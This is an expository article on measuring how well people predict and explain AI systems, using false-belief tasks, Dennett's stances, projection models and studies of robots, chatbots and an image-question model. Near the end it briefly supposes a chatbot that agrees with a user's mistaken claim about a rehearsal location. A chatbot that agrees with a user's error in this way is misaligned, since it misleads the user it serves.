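# Testing How Well People Understand an AI System: Prediction and Explanation Tests Modelled on Theory of Mind

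## What it means to test a person's understanding of an AI system

A test of how well a person understands an AI system asks the person to say what the system will do, or why it did something, and checks the answer against the facts about the system. Psychologists have long used similar tests of how well people understand one another. They call the underlying ability theory of mind, which means attributing beliefs, goals and knowledge to others and using them to predict and explain what others do. David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in 1978, in a paper about chimpanzees. The psychologist Alan Leslie (1994) describes it as the ability to "predict, explain and interpret" behaviour in terms of mental states. The word "theory" fits because people can't observe another mind directly and have to infer mental states from behaviour.

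### The false-belief task

The best-known test of theory of mind is the Sally-Anne task. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith adapted it from a puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner and gave it to 61 children in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (1985). The experimenter introduces two dolls, Sally and Anne, and checks that the child knows which is which. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

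The child knows that the marble is in the box, but Sally did not see it moved, so the right answer is the basket. Twenty-three of the 27 children without a diagnosis gave that answer, as did 12 of the 14 with Down syndrome, but only 4 of the 20 autistic children did. Researchers still dispute what the task reveals about autism, since some autistic children pass it. Children younger than about four mostly choose the box.

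The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If she had stayed in the room and watched Anne move the marble, she would look in the box. A child with no notion of other minds would also answer "the box", simply by reporting where the marble is, so the experimenter would learn nothing from the correct answer. Reporting the marble's location and reasoning about Sally's belief give different answers only when her belief differs from what the child knows.

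### Putting a machine in Sally's place

The same test design works with an adult in place of the child and an AI system in place of Sally. The adult is the observer, and the AI system is the target system. For example, a shop's chatbot answers customers' questions about prices using a copy of the price list that the shop's computer makes every midnight. This morning the owner cut the price of a kettle from £30 to £25. An observer who knows all this has to predict what the chatbot will answer when a customer asks the price of the kettle.

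The right prediction is £30. An observer who says £25 has assumed that the system knows what she knows. Young children make the same mistake, which is called projection. Researchers have already given human participants false-belief stories about robots.

None of this tests whether the chatbot itself has a theory of mind. Researchers have also given Sally-Anne stories to large language models, the text-producing programs behind most current chatbots. In those studies the model is tested in place of the child, and the leading models now routinely pass the classic versions. *Evaluating Understanding*, by Bieger and Thórisson, distinguishes an AI system trying to understand some phenomenon from a person trying to understand the AI system's decisions. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. For example, a model could pass every false-belief story and still baffle its users, while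 people can easily predict a thermostat, which could not pass any.

### Three routes to a prediction

A person can arrive at £30 in more than one way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three, which he called stances, using a chess-playing computer as his example (Dennett (1971), *Intentional Systems*).

From the physical stance, the observer predicts the machine's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. To predict the chatbot's reply, she would have to trace electrical charges through the processors until characters appeared on a screen. Dennett thought this would work in principle but would be "a pointless and herculean labor". The stance is useful when something breaks. For example, she needs it to predict that no reply will come if somebody has unplugged the server.

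From the design stance, the observer predicts from what each part is for, assuming that each part works. The computer copies the list at midnight and the chatbot looks up the kettle in the copy, so the chatbot will answer £30. The prediction fails if a part malfunctions, for instance if the copying program crashed two nights ago and the chatbot is still using an even older list.

An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. She ascribes information and goals to it and works out the most sensible thing for it to do. If the chatbot "believes" that the kettle costs £30 and "wants" to give customers the right price, she predicts that it will answer £30. She can do this without knowing anything about programs, but she has to assume that the machine works as designed and that the design is good. Her prediction will be wrong if the chatbot tends to read the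 wrong row of the table and quote the price of a toaster, or if she ascribes the wrong information to it. Dennett's method requires her to include the system's misinformation along with its information, which the child must also do for Sally to answer the Sally-Anne question.

Dennett argued that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. This applies even more to a large language model, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that someone wrote down. Dennett did not claim that the chess computer really had beliefs, and he pointed out that the calculation and the prediction are the same whether one speaks of beliefs or "belief-analogues". A test designer can therefore give full marks to an observer who talks about what the chatbot wants without first settling whether it wants anything. However, the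 success of the intentional stance in familiar cases is a weak reason to expect it to work in very different ones, unless the observer can also explain why the system behaves as if it were rational.

People seem to adopt this stance more by default than by choice. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that people fill gaps in their understanding of a machine with human-like motives, and that both laypeople and students trained in AI do this.

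### Predicting, explaining, feeling sure, trusting

In everyday talk, people use "understanding" a system to mean four things that a test has to separate: predicting what the system will do, explaining why it does it, feeling that one understands it, and trusting it. Four people around the shop each have exactly one of these.

A shop assistant has noticed that the shop chatbot's prices always match yesterday's labels. He can predict its answers almost perfectly, but he admits that he has no idea why the pattern holds, and he tells customers to ignore the chatbot. A technician has traced one wrong answer to a copying failure during the night. She can explain that answer, but the failures are intermittent, so she can't predict what the chatbot will quote tomorrow. She would not claim to understand it or rely on it. One customer is certain that the chatbot quotes higher prices to people who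 seem to be in a hurry. His predictions are bad, his explanation is false and he refuses to use the chatbot, yet he feels that he understands it completely. Another customer trusts every price because the shop has never cheated her, and she cheerfully admits that she doesn't know how the chatbot works or what it will say next.

The technician's case is less clear-cut than the others. Jacovi and colleagues hold that an explanation has succeeded when it leaves the listener with a mental model, a working picture of the system, that new cases do not contradict. Their example is a self-driving car that drove at 50 km/h past a 20 km/h sign because debris on its camera made it misread the sign, then hit a bump, left the road and crashed into a wall. Someone who accepts this account should expect a car with a clean camera to slow down. By the same standard, the technician can make a prediction: if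 she learns that last night's copy failed, she will expect a stale price. But she does not know the cause in advance. The ability to explain and the ability to predict can therefore occur separately in practice, but an explanation that supported no predictions under any conditions would be hard to accept as an explanation.

Asking people how well they understand an AI system cannot replace testing them, because studies have found that the two can give different results. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 papers in which people worked with explanations of AI models. The explanations tended to increase people's sense that they understood the model, but had mixed effects on tests of their understanding. In a related bias, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, laypeople overestimate how well they understand complex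 systems. The survey cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which participants rated their own understanding lower after they had to use it. In contrast, Cheng and colleagues found that letting people see a model's inner workings improved their measured understanding but did not significantly change how much they felt they understood.

Trust is harder to define, since people mean different things by it. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) raises the question of whether it refers to faith in a model's performance, to robustness or to some other property of its decisions. Some researchers ask people how much they trust a system, while others count how often people follow its suggestions. Rong and colleagues note that the two measures can disagree, because some users say they trust a system but don't follow its suggestions. Users can also trust a system too much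 and accept its wrong decisions, or too little and reject its correct ones. To avoid both errors, a user needs some idea of when the system fails, which a prediction test can measure directly.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Machine-learning researchers came to prediction tests because they had many methods for explaining models but no agreed way to find out whether the explanations helped anybody. An early paper, *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016), proposed helping users build better mental models by showing them typical examples from a body of data together with "criticisms", cases that the typical examples fail to represent. A pilot study with human subjects suggested that the method did help. The next year, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) set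 out two tasks for people that have been the standard forms of prediction test ever since.

In forward simulation, the observer sees an input, with or without an explanation, and predicts the system's output. Researchers call observers' accuracy on this task the system's simulatability. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that the observer must name the model's output "regardless of the true output". If a kettle costs £25 but the system says £30, the correct prediction is £30. This follows the logic of the Sally-Anne task, with the system's error in place of Sally's mistaken belief. Items the system gets right are weak evidence of understanding, because an observer who merely knows the right answer will also score on them. Where no answer is right or wrong, as when a chatbot decides whether to tell a joke, the informative cases are those in which the system does something the observer would not have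 done.

In counterfactual simulation, the observer knows what the system did with one input and has to reason about a changed one. Doshi-Velez and Kim had the observer say what must change in the input to produce a desired output, though they allowed for "related variants". In Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), the experimenter instead alters the input and the observer predicts the new output. As far as Hase and Bansal knew, nobody had measured this for a machine-learning model before. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines counterfactual simulation in the same way. Predicting the output is easier to score than naming a change, because the tester can run the system on each altered input and record one answer, whereas many different changes may produce a desired output.

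### Baselines

A raw score in such a test means little without a baseline, the score that a rule reaches with no understanding of the system at all. Always naming the system's commonest answer is the usual rule. The gain over baseline then measures how far the observer has got beyond it:

gain over baseline = (observer's score − baseline) ÷ (perfect score − baseline)

Suppose the shop's chatbot also decides on refunds, and refuses 160 of the 200 requests in a test. Someone who answers "refused" every time scores 80%. An observer who gets 170 right scores 85%, so her gain is (85 − 80) ÷ (100 − 80) = 0.25, a quarter of the possible improvement over always answering "refused". If another shop's chatbot refuses half of its requests, always answering "refused" scores 50%, and an observer who scores 75% has a gain of (75 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 0.5, which reflects more understanding than the first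 observer's 85%. An observer who scores lower than someone who always answers "refused" has a negative gain.

Because prices vary, always guessing the most common price would almost always be wrong. But if the chatbot quotes the correct price 95 times in 100, assuming it is right scores 95%. A tester who compares observers only with the most-common-price rule will mistake their knowledge of kettle prices for an understanding of the chatbot. The formula also assumes that observers give a single answer. If they state how confident they are, their predictions should be graded with probability scores.

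### Beyond prediction

An observer can make even a large gain by noticing a regularity they cannot explain, as with the shop assistant. Bieger and Thórisson make a similar point about machines, that knowing only correlations is often enough for prediction. They propose four kinds of test for whether an AI system understands something: prediction, goal achievement, explanation and re-creation. They regard prediction alone as the least thorough evaluation and say that adding the other tests improves it. A tester can also give all four to a human observer.

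A prediction test can also cover earlier events. For example, we could tell the observer that the chatbot has just quoted £30 and ask her what the price list contained at midnight. In a goal-achievement test, she might have to make the chatbot quote £25 before noon without changing its program. If she understands the chatbot, she will run the copying job again. Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual task, finding the change that yields a desired output, is also a goal-achievement test. There is some evidence that such tests measure something that forward simulation misses. Rong and colleagues cite work by Arora and colleagues in which asking people to manipulate the model's output revealed differences that did not show up in forward simulation.

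In an explanation test, the observer has to pick out the causes that matter and leave out the rest. Her answer should include the midnight copy but not the wording of the customer's question. Bieger and Thórisson also recommend moving between levels of detail, since this shows where an understander's knowledge runs out. Re-creation is the most demanding test. It requires a model that leaves no aspect of the phenomenon unexplained, though not a physical copy. For the shop's chatbot, an observer might write a page of instructions that a colleague could follow by hand to produce the same prices. Nobody could write such a page for an entire large language model, so for those systems the test makes sense only for a narrow piece of behaviour, such as which requests the model refuses.

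An observer may give a wrong answer in any of these tests because her picture of the system is false, or because she made a mistake in reasoning from an accurate one. Inferring the cause of an output is particularly difficult because several causes can produce the same output, and even perfect knowledge of the system may not be enough to tell which one did.

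## Whether people separate what the system believes from what they believe

To catch observers projecting, researchers have kept the plot of the Sally-Anne task and given Sally's part to a robot.

### False-belief tasks with a robot

*Theory of Robot Mind* describes an experiment with autistic and non-autistic children in which the character is a robot called Naonao. Naonao holds a ball, says it will put the ball in a box and come back for it later, and leaves the room. The experimenter has the child move the ball from the box into a bag, then asks where the ball is now, where it was before Naonao left, and where Naonao will look for it first. The first two questions are controls. If a child says Naonao will look in the bag but has also forgotten that the ball was in the box, she may just have lost track of the story.

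The robot in that story is out of the room, so people don't have to wonder what it can see. Often, though, people don't know what a robot can perceive. *Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) reports four experiments, with 155 adults, on what people assume. Participants watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, with two baskets in front of it and a ball in one of them. The experimenter drew a curtain in front of the robot and silently moved the ball to the other basket. The robot then had to point with one of its arms to answer a question about where the ball was. An eye tracker recorded which arm participants looked at before the robot moved, and nobody asked them for a prediction.

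In the first experiment, thirty participants saw a blackout curtain. Of the 13 who looked at either arm in time, 11 looked at the one on the side of the old basket. They knew that the ball had moved and expected the robot not to know, so they passed by the standard of the Sally-Anne task. But they had also assumed that the robot's eyes work like human eyes. If the robot had carried a sensor that sees through cloth, that assumption would have made all 11 predictions wrong, even though the participants reasoned correctly from it. A young child who fails the Sally-Anne task makes the different mistake of assuming that Sally knows what the child knows.

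Another 30 participants saw a transparent shower curtain. Four of their 10 gazes went to the side of the old basket and six to the side of the new one. This nearly even split suggests they weren't sure that a robot could see through clear plastic, but Thellman and Ziemke acknowledge that 10 gazes are too few to reveal a small or medium-sized tendency.

People seem more willing to assume that a robot hears as humans do. The second experiment used the blackout curtain again, but the containers made distinctive noises from which a human listener could have worked out where the ball had gone. All eight usable gazes went to the same arm, and Thellman and Ziemke conclude that participants expected the robot to recognise the sounds. However, they report that this was the left arm, which in their design would mean that the robot had heard nothing. This is probably a slip, but it makes the result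 less secure than the others.

### Learning what a robot can see

The third experiment gave the participants from the first a chance to find out that they were wrong. The robot behind the blackout curtain always pointed to the ball's real location, and the robot behind the transparent curtain never did. On the first trial, 26% of the gazes were correct (6 of 23), rising to 64% on the second and then 73%, 75% and 69%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the gain over baseline went from −0.48 on the first trial to 0.38 on the fifth. People who know nothing about a system should score near the baseline, so participants who started this far below it must have been applying a definite but false idea of how the system works.

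Thellman and Ziemke describe the improvement as people "tuning in" to the robot's perception. The experimenters alternated the direction in which they moved the ball, so participants could not succeed by watching one arm. But they could have succeeded by noticing that the robot always points at the ball, without considering what it sees. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to change the situation, for example by turning the robot to face the wall, and see whether participants' predictions change too.

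In the last experiment, 32 people read a description of the robot's abilities before each trial (for instance, that it can see through things that are opaque to humans) and 33 did not. The informed group got 63% of its predictions right and the other group 44%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .106), and Thellman and Ziemke conclude that verbal information might not help much. That seems too pessimistic. A difference of 19 percentage points is large, and the experiment, with 74 gazes, was too small to settle whether the information helps. In the blackout trial alone, the information raised accuracy by 42 points, which was significant.

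The whole study has the same weakness. In a typical trial, only about 38% of the participants looked at an arm early enough for the look to be counted. A tester who asked adults to state their predictions would get an answer from everyone, but the adults would have time to reflect, and their answers might differ from what they spontaneously expect.

The difficulty also affects explanations. Thellman and Ziemke, in *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, argue that people can make sense of a robot only if they can reliably judge what it knows about its surroundings. If a delivery robot stops in front of a glass door that it cannot see and reports an obstacle ahead, a bystander who assumes it can see the door will look for the obstacle in the wrong place.

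### A formal theory of projection

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes a theory of projection that yields numerical predictions. In this theory, people with no other information expect an AI system to decide as they would. When they see an explanation of the system's decision, they compare it with the explanation they would have given and revise their expectation accordingly.

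The theory concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a class such as "toaster". The explanations are saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that most influenced the classification. The observer's expectation follows Bayes' rule:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) ÷ Σ p(e | c′, x) × P(c′ | x)

Here x is the picture, c is a class and e is the saliency map. The prior, P(c | x), is the observer's probability, before she sees the map, that the system will choose c. Projection affects this term. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), is the probability that she would have offered this map herself if she had to justify c. The denominator sums over every available class c′ so that the probabilities add up to one. The left-hand side is her probability that the system will choose c once she has seen the map.

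For the likelihood, Yang and colleagues borrowed a law from the psychologist Roger Shepard, according to which people generalize less and less from one thing to another as the two become less similar, roughly along an exponential curve:

p(e | c, x) = λ × exp(−λ × (1 − sim))

The term sim measures how much the map overlaps with the one people would draw for class c, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). λ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the overlap shrinks, and is the only parameter in the model that the researchers fitted to data.

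In an invented example, an observer expects the system to call a picture "toaster" with probability 0.7 and "quill" with probability 0.3. The saliency map has a similarity of 0.4 to the map she would draw for a toaster and 0.8 to the one she would draw for a quill. If λ is 3, the exponential terms are about 0.17 and 0.55. Multiplying them by the priors gives 0.12 for "toaster" and 0.16 for "quill", so her probability for "quill" rises from 0.3 to just under 0.6. She now leans towards "quill" as the system's answer, though she would not have given that answer herself.

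The experiment used 89 pictures, of which the ResNet-50 classifier had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants had to say which of two labels, one correct and one incorrect, the classifier had chosen. Where the classifier had made a mistake, the incorrect label was its actual answer. Forty-one people saw only the pictures, and their choices were used as the prior. Forty-six also saw the saliency maps. A further 137 people outlined the regions that mattered for one label or the other, and their drawings were used in place of the maps an observer would have produced.

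Without the maps, people predicted that the system would choose the correct label 73% of the time, although it had done so for only 34% of the pictures. The regression that Yang and colleagues report implies that these people predicted the system's choice correctly for 86% of the pictures it had got right and 33% of those it had got wrong. With the maps, the figures were about 83% and 47%, the second still slightly worse than chance. The maps therefore helped people predict the system's mistakes, where projection misled them, but made them slightly worse at predicting its correct answers. By the same regression, participants scored about 51% overall without the maps and 59% with them, while always predicting the incorrect label would have scored 66%. This baseline is rather unfair to them, since they presumably didn't know that the researchers had chosen a set with so many mistakes.

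The model reproduced this pattern without any information about which pictures the system had got wrong. The accuracy it predicted for each picture had a rank correlation of .86 with the accuracy people achieved. Part of that agreement comes from the model's prior, which is the measured behaviour of the people who saw no maps. But the full model predicted people's answers significantly better than the prior alone, so the comparison of maps also improved the predictions.

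The evidence that people project is weaker than the evidence for how they use the maps, because the pictures were easy for humans. Someone who thinks the system will see what they see and someone who thinks such systems are usually right would both choose the correct label, but only the first is projecting. To separate the two, a test needs questions on which people disagree with one another.

### Projection where there is no right answer

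He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, used questions of that kind. In January 2025 they paid 300 people in the United States to make nine economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger or to stake on a gamble. The participants then predicted the average choice a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had made on behalf of a user in the same nine problems and one new one. They saw the instructions the chatbot had received and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the true average.

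In every problem, the participants' average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the chatbot's. Individual predictions also leaned towards the predictor's own choice, so that people who gave away more tokens expected the chatbot to give away more. A general belief that chatbots are accurate, or that they resemble people, cannot explain that second pattern, because everyone was predicting the same chatbot. He and colleagues therefore distinguish anthropomorphic projection, which treats the system as a typical human, from self-projection, which treats it as oneself. They combine the two in a formula for what a person expects the system to do:

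expected choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × b

The term b is the amount by which the system's real choice differs from the human average. An observer with r = 1 and ρ = 0 predicts perfectly. A smaller r means more anthropomorphic projection, and a larger ρ means more self-projection. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people give away 30 tokens on average and the chatbot gives 50, so b is 20. A person who would give 10 tokens, and who has ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, expects the chatbot to give 5 + 15 + 5 = 25, half of what it gives. He and colleagues' data ruled out a model with only one of the two kinds of projection.

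The researchers found no evidence that regular users predicted the chatbot's choices more accurately, or that self-projection varied much with experience. They repeated the experiment in September 2025 with 300 new participants, who predicted other people's choices instead of a chatbot's. These participants projected about as strongly, but their predictions were substantially more accurate. Projection seems to be an ordinary social habit that causes less error when people predict each other, because people are fairly alike.

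In a theoretical part of the paper, He and colleagues show that anthropomorphic projection can make a user worse off when the system improves, because it affects what she delegates. Suppose a user notices only half of a system's bias and would lose 1 unit by deciding without studying the problem. The loss from delegating grows with the square of the bias. If the bias is 2.1, she perceives 1.05, expects to lose about 1.1 units by delegating, and declines. If the developer reduces the bias to 1.9, she perceives 0.95 and expects to lose only 0.9 units. Unless she would lose even less by studying the problem herself, she delegates and loses 3.6 units, when deciding without studying it would have lost her only 1.

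GPT-4o is now several generations old, and He and colleagues expect that newer models may behave more as people predict. They think self-projection will last longer. If people with different preferences predict the same system's choice and each leans towards their own, they can't all be right, however good the system becomes.

### Generalizing from one answer to the next

Before using a chatbot for a task, people often try it on something else and judge from the result. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this inference, which they call the human generalization function. Their respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. This measures whether people expect a correct answer, which is easier to predict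 than the answer itself. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law and mathematics exams and reasoning puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's expectations, and used more of those in the next stage. They then tested BERT on 492 new pairs. BERT ranked a pair that had changed people's expectations above one that had not 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A rule based only on whether the model had got the earlier question right scored 60%, and GPT-4, shown ten examples, scored 64%.

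So people generalize in a regular way, and some of the patterns that BERT picked up seem sensible for judging a human. A wrong answer was more likely to change people's expectations than a right one (46% against 32%). Seeing a model answer an easy question correctly did little to raise people's confidence that it would answer a hard one, but seeing it fail the easy question made them doubt it on the hard one too. According to He and colleagues, Dreyfuss and Raux also showed in 2024 that people judge language models by what humans find difficult, even though this standard does not fit the models. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites a similar finding by Papenmeier and colleagues, whose participants thought a predictive model was less accurate when it failed at tasks described as easy. The 2026 paper's own preregistered experiment examined behaviour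 instead of beliefs, testing whether errors on easy tasks put people off using a tool more than errors on hard ones.

People can misjudge a system if they generalize about it as they would about a person, because its abilities may not go together as a person's do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is more capable, but a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem will trust it with all her mathematics. If she has equal numbers of the three kinds of problem, it will get a third of them wrong. She will use the weaker model only for arithmetic, where it makes no mistakes. Real models show similar gaps. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly answered an economics question about saving and spending but then failed a basic arithmetic problem that respondents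 expected it to solve.

Vafa and colleagues went on to compare eight language models by how well people's expectations would match their performance. For each question they computed

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, b is the observer's confidence that it will, and α is the weight on the model's errors. They then rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. The weight corresponds to how cautious a user is. With α = 1 she uses the model whenever she is at least 50% confident in it, and with α = 99 she requires 99%. For the 50% user, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models (0.569) and the small Alpaca 7B the worst (0.466). For the 99% user the order reversed, with Alpaca at 0.392 and GPT-4 at 0.379. The researchers conclude that larger models can induce false confidence, because a few good answers lead people to expect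 too much.

The argument is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people are about questions the model gets wrong. Scores of 0.392 and 0.379 mean that this confidence was a little over 60% for both models. A gap of 0.013, estimated from 500 sampled pairs of questions, could easily be noise. The survey also asked people about hypothetical models rather than these eight, so the values of b in the comparison are BERT's estimates of what people would have believed. There is stronger evidence that people were poor at anticipating the errors of any of the models, large or small.

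It is unclear whether people would do better after more than one example. Thellman and Ziemke's participants needed only a few trials to adjust to a robot with odd eyesight. But *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, and keep expecting this after seeing evidence against it. People may find it easier to learn about one surprising ability than about an unfamiliar pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

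### A false-belief item for a chatbot

None of these studies puts a chatbot in Sally's role. The made-up item below shows how a tester could do this.

A choir secretary pastes the spring programme, which lists Thursday's rehearsal in the church hall, into a chatbot and asks it to draft a newsletter. An hour later the caretaker calls to say that the boiler has broken down and the rehearsal will be in the school instead. She doesn't tell the chatbot, which has no access to her calls, her email or the internet. She then returns to the same conversation and asks where Thursday's rehearsal is. What will the chatbot answer?

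An observer who says "the church hall" has separated what she knows from the information the chatbot has. One who says "the school" has either projected her own knowledge onto the chatbot or assumed that it can listen to telephone calls. The robot experiments distinguished these two errors, and a control question about what information the chatbot received will show which one she made. If she says that the chatbot won't know, she may not realise that it can still use a document from earlier in the conversation. If she expects it to name the church hall but advise the secretary to check, her prediction is more specific and may well be right for a cautious chatbot.

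The fact has to be private, because the chatbot might have learned about a public event in training, and the tester could not be sure what information it had. The item also needs a second version in which the secretary types in the news about the boiler, so that the expected answer becomes "the school". Without this version, an observer could score full marks by assuming that chatbots are always out of date. Finally, the tester has to ask the real chatbot the question, preferably many times, and mark the observers against its answers, because "the church hall" is only the tester's prediction of what it will say.

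### Whether the system needs to have beliefs

Some would object that the item has no right answer because a chatbot has no beliefs. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition*, a review of research that uses humanoid robots as social partners, holds that before researchers adapt theory-of-mind tasks to robots, they must establish whether it makes sense to speak of theory of mind in relation to an artificial agent, and whether people attribute mental states to robots.

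The test needs only the observer's prediction and the system's behaviour. For example, Thellman and Ziemke's robot could not see, so it had no beliefs about the ball based on sight. It still pointed to one basket or the other, so the participants' predictions could be checked by whether they had looked at the correct arm. For the choir item, the tester has to know what text the chatbot received and what it answered, and can read both in the log.

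The observer does not have to think that the chatbot really has beliefs either. Datteri (2025) sets out the long-standing view that a person may attribute a belief to a robot without thinking that it has any. The usual illustration is an experiment by Heider and Simmel, whose participants described moving geometric shapes as though they had motives. People's responses in theory-of-mind tests do not seem to depend on whether they think machines have minds. When people took five established tests, including a false-belief test, about a human and three robots of varying human likeness, they responded in much the same way to all four as long as the social cues were similar and easy to interpret. Their responses were not associated with whether they said that the robots had minds.

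If the test does not depend on beliefs, passing it does not show that the observer attributed any to the system. She may have answered "the church hall" because she thought the chatbot believed the programme, or because she thought it copied from whatever text it was given. To find out how people think about machines, a psychologist would have to ask them separately.

The two ways of thinking lead to different predictions when a chatbot's answers are inconsistent. Suppose it says "the church hall" when the secretary asks where the rehearsal is, but agrees with her when she asks, "It's in the school, isn't it?" An observer who thinks the chatbot has a settled belief about the rehearsal will wrongly expect it to correct her, while one who thinks of it as a program that tends to agree with its user will predict both answers correctly.

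## Predicting the answers and failures of an image-question model

Vafa and colleagues' respondents saw a language model answer one question, then judged how well it would do on another. In an earlier experiment, people saw fifty answers from a single system and then predicted fifty more. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) argued that most research on collaboration between people and AI tried to make the AI better at understanding people. They said that a person who works with an imperfect system also needs a "theory of AI's mind", meaning a sense of its strengths, weaknesses, beliefs and quirks. They expected laypeople only to develop an intuition for what the system will do, not to know how it works inside.

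### A system with regular quirks

The system, which the researchers nicknamed Vicki, took a picture and a question about it and chose its answer from a fixed list of 1,000. It was trained on 248,349 pairs of questions and pictures. It answered 62.2% of the questions in a standard test correctly, which was the best result in the field when its designers published it in 2016. People answered 83.3% correctly.

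Many of Vicki's mistakes followed a pattern. When asked the colour of a small object, such as a soda can, Vicki often named the most prominent colour in the picture. It tended to answer "2" to questions that began "How many", and "yellow" to questions about the colour of a banana, whatever the picture showed. In 49% of cases, its answer did not change after the first half of the question. It also had no way to reject a question that made no sense. When asked the colour of the grass in a picture without grass, it might answer "blue" because most of the picture was blue. People would rarely make such mistakes, so an observer who assumes that Vicki thinks like a person will fail to predict them.

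### Failure prediction and knowledge prediction

In failure prediction, the participant sees the picture and the question, but not Vicki's answer, and says whether that answer will be correct. The researchers counted an answer as correct if at least three of ten people had given it for the same question. In knowledge prediction, the participant has to pick Vicki's exact answer from the list of 1,000.

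Knowledge prediction is a form of forward simulation. Failure prediction requires less, because someone who knows that Vicki can't count crowds can predict that it will fail on a picture of a football stadium without knowing what number it will give. But someone who can predict Vicki's answer and see the picture will usually know whether the answer is right.

Knowledge prediction also works where no correct answer exists. The researchers paired some pictures with unrelated questions, such as asking what the people were doing in a picture that contained no people. Vicki still had to answer, and participants could not predict its answer just by describing what they saw.

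The researchers had in mind users who could not easily check the pictures themselves, such as a blind person or an analyst with hours of surveillance video. These users would have to judge from the circumstances whether to rely on Vicki.

### Predictions without training

The researchers first tested people who knew only that Vicki was an AI trained to answer questions about images. In the failure prediction task, 88 people recruited online judged whether Vicki would correctly answer 1,000 questions, each paired with an image. They were right 59.88% of the time, slightly worse than the 61.52% they would have scored by always guessing that Vicki would succeed (a gain of −0.04 over this baseline).

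That baseline always predicts success, so it misses every failure. If successes and failures count equally, its accuracy falls to 50% and the participants' becomes 54.24%, a gain of 0.08. The participants therefore knew only a little about when Vicki would fail. They predicted success for 75.46% of the pairs. These figures imply that they expected Vicki to succeed on about 79% of the questions it got right and about 70% of those it got wrong, so they predicted only about 30% of its failures. They were often optimistic about counting questions, which systems of this kind handled badly.

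In knowledge prediction, another 173 people correctly predicted Vicki's answer 24.81% of the time. Always choosing "yes", Vicki's most common answer, scored 15.79%, so their gain was 0.11.

The 24.81% score is weak evidence that people understood anything particular to Vicki. It looks better than the result for failure prediction, but the baseline is too easy. Of the 1,000 pairs in the knowledge test, 700 had a question that fitted the picture, and Vicki answered about 62% of such questions correctly in the failure test, which drew on the same pool. Someone who knew nothing about Vicki's quirks, but gave the true answer to those 700 and used Vicki's wording whenever Vicki was right, would have scored about 43%. The participants scored well below that, probably in part because near-synonyms counted as different answers. In a later condition, one participant asked the researchers to choose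 a single phrasing for "night" and "day".

### Fifty examples with feedback

To test whether people could learn to predict Vicki, the researchers gave each participant one question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What room is this?", and 100 pictures. Participants in the feedback group made a prediction for each of the first 50 pictures and immediately saw whether Vicki had been right (in failure prediction) or what it had answered (in knowledge prediction). They also saw a running score and could scroll back through earlier pictures. They got no feedback on the last 50, and only these counted as the test. A comparison group went through the same 100 pictures without feedback.

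The experiment used seven questions and assigned two people to each question in each condition. For knowledge prediction, the researchers drew the pictures at random. Earlier work suggested that about 79% of random pairings of questions and pictures make no sense, so true answers would have been of little use.

| Task | Baseline | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure prediction | 58.29% (always "correct") | 62.66% (gain 0.10) | 75.75% (gain 0.42) |
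| Knowledge prediction | 31.43% (commonest answer to each question) | 21.27% (gain −0.15) | 51.11% (gain 0.29) |

Feedback raised failure prediction by 13.09 percentage points and knowledge prediction by 29.84. The baseline for knowledge prediction is a fair standard only for the people who had seen 50 of Vicki's answers, since nobody had told the others which answers Vicki gave most often. If the people with feedback had learned only to repeat the most common answer, their accuracy would have risen from 21% to about 31%, a third of their actual improvement. The other two-thirds must have come from noticing how Vicki's answers varied with the picture.

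For "Is it raining?", people learned that Vicki usually answers "no". For "What time is it?", they learned that it answers with words like "daytime" instead of clock times, and they could then look for what in the picture went with each word. One participant remarked that Vicki answered noon or morning whenever there was food. For "How many people are there?", people realised that Vicki based its answer on the general look of the scene instead of counting in detail.

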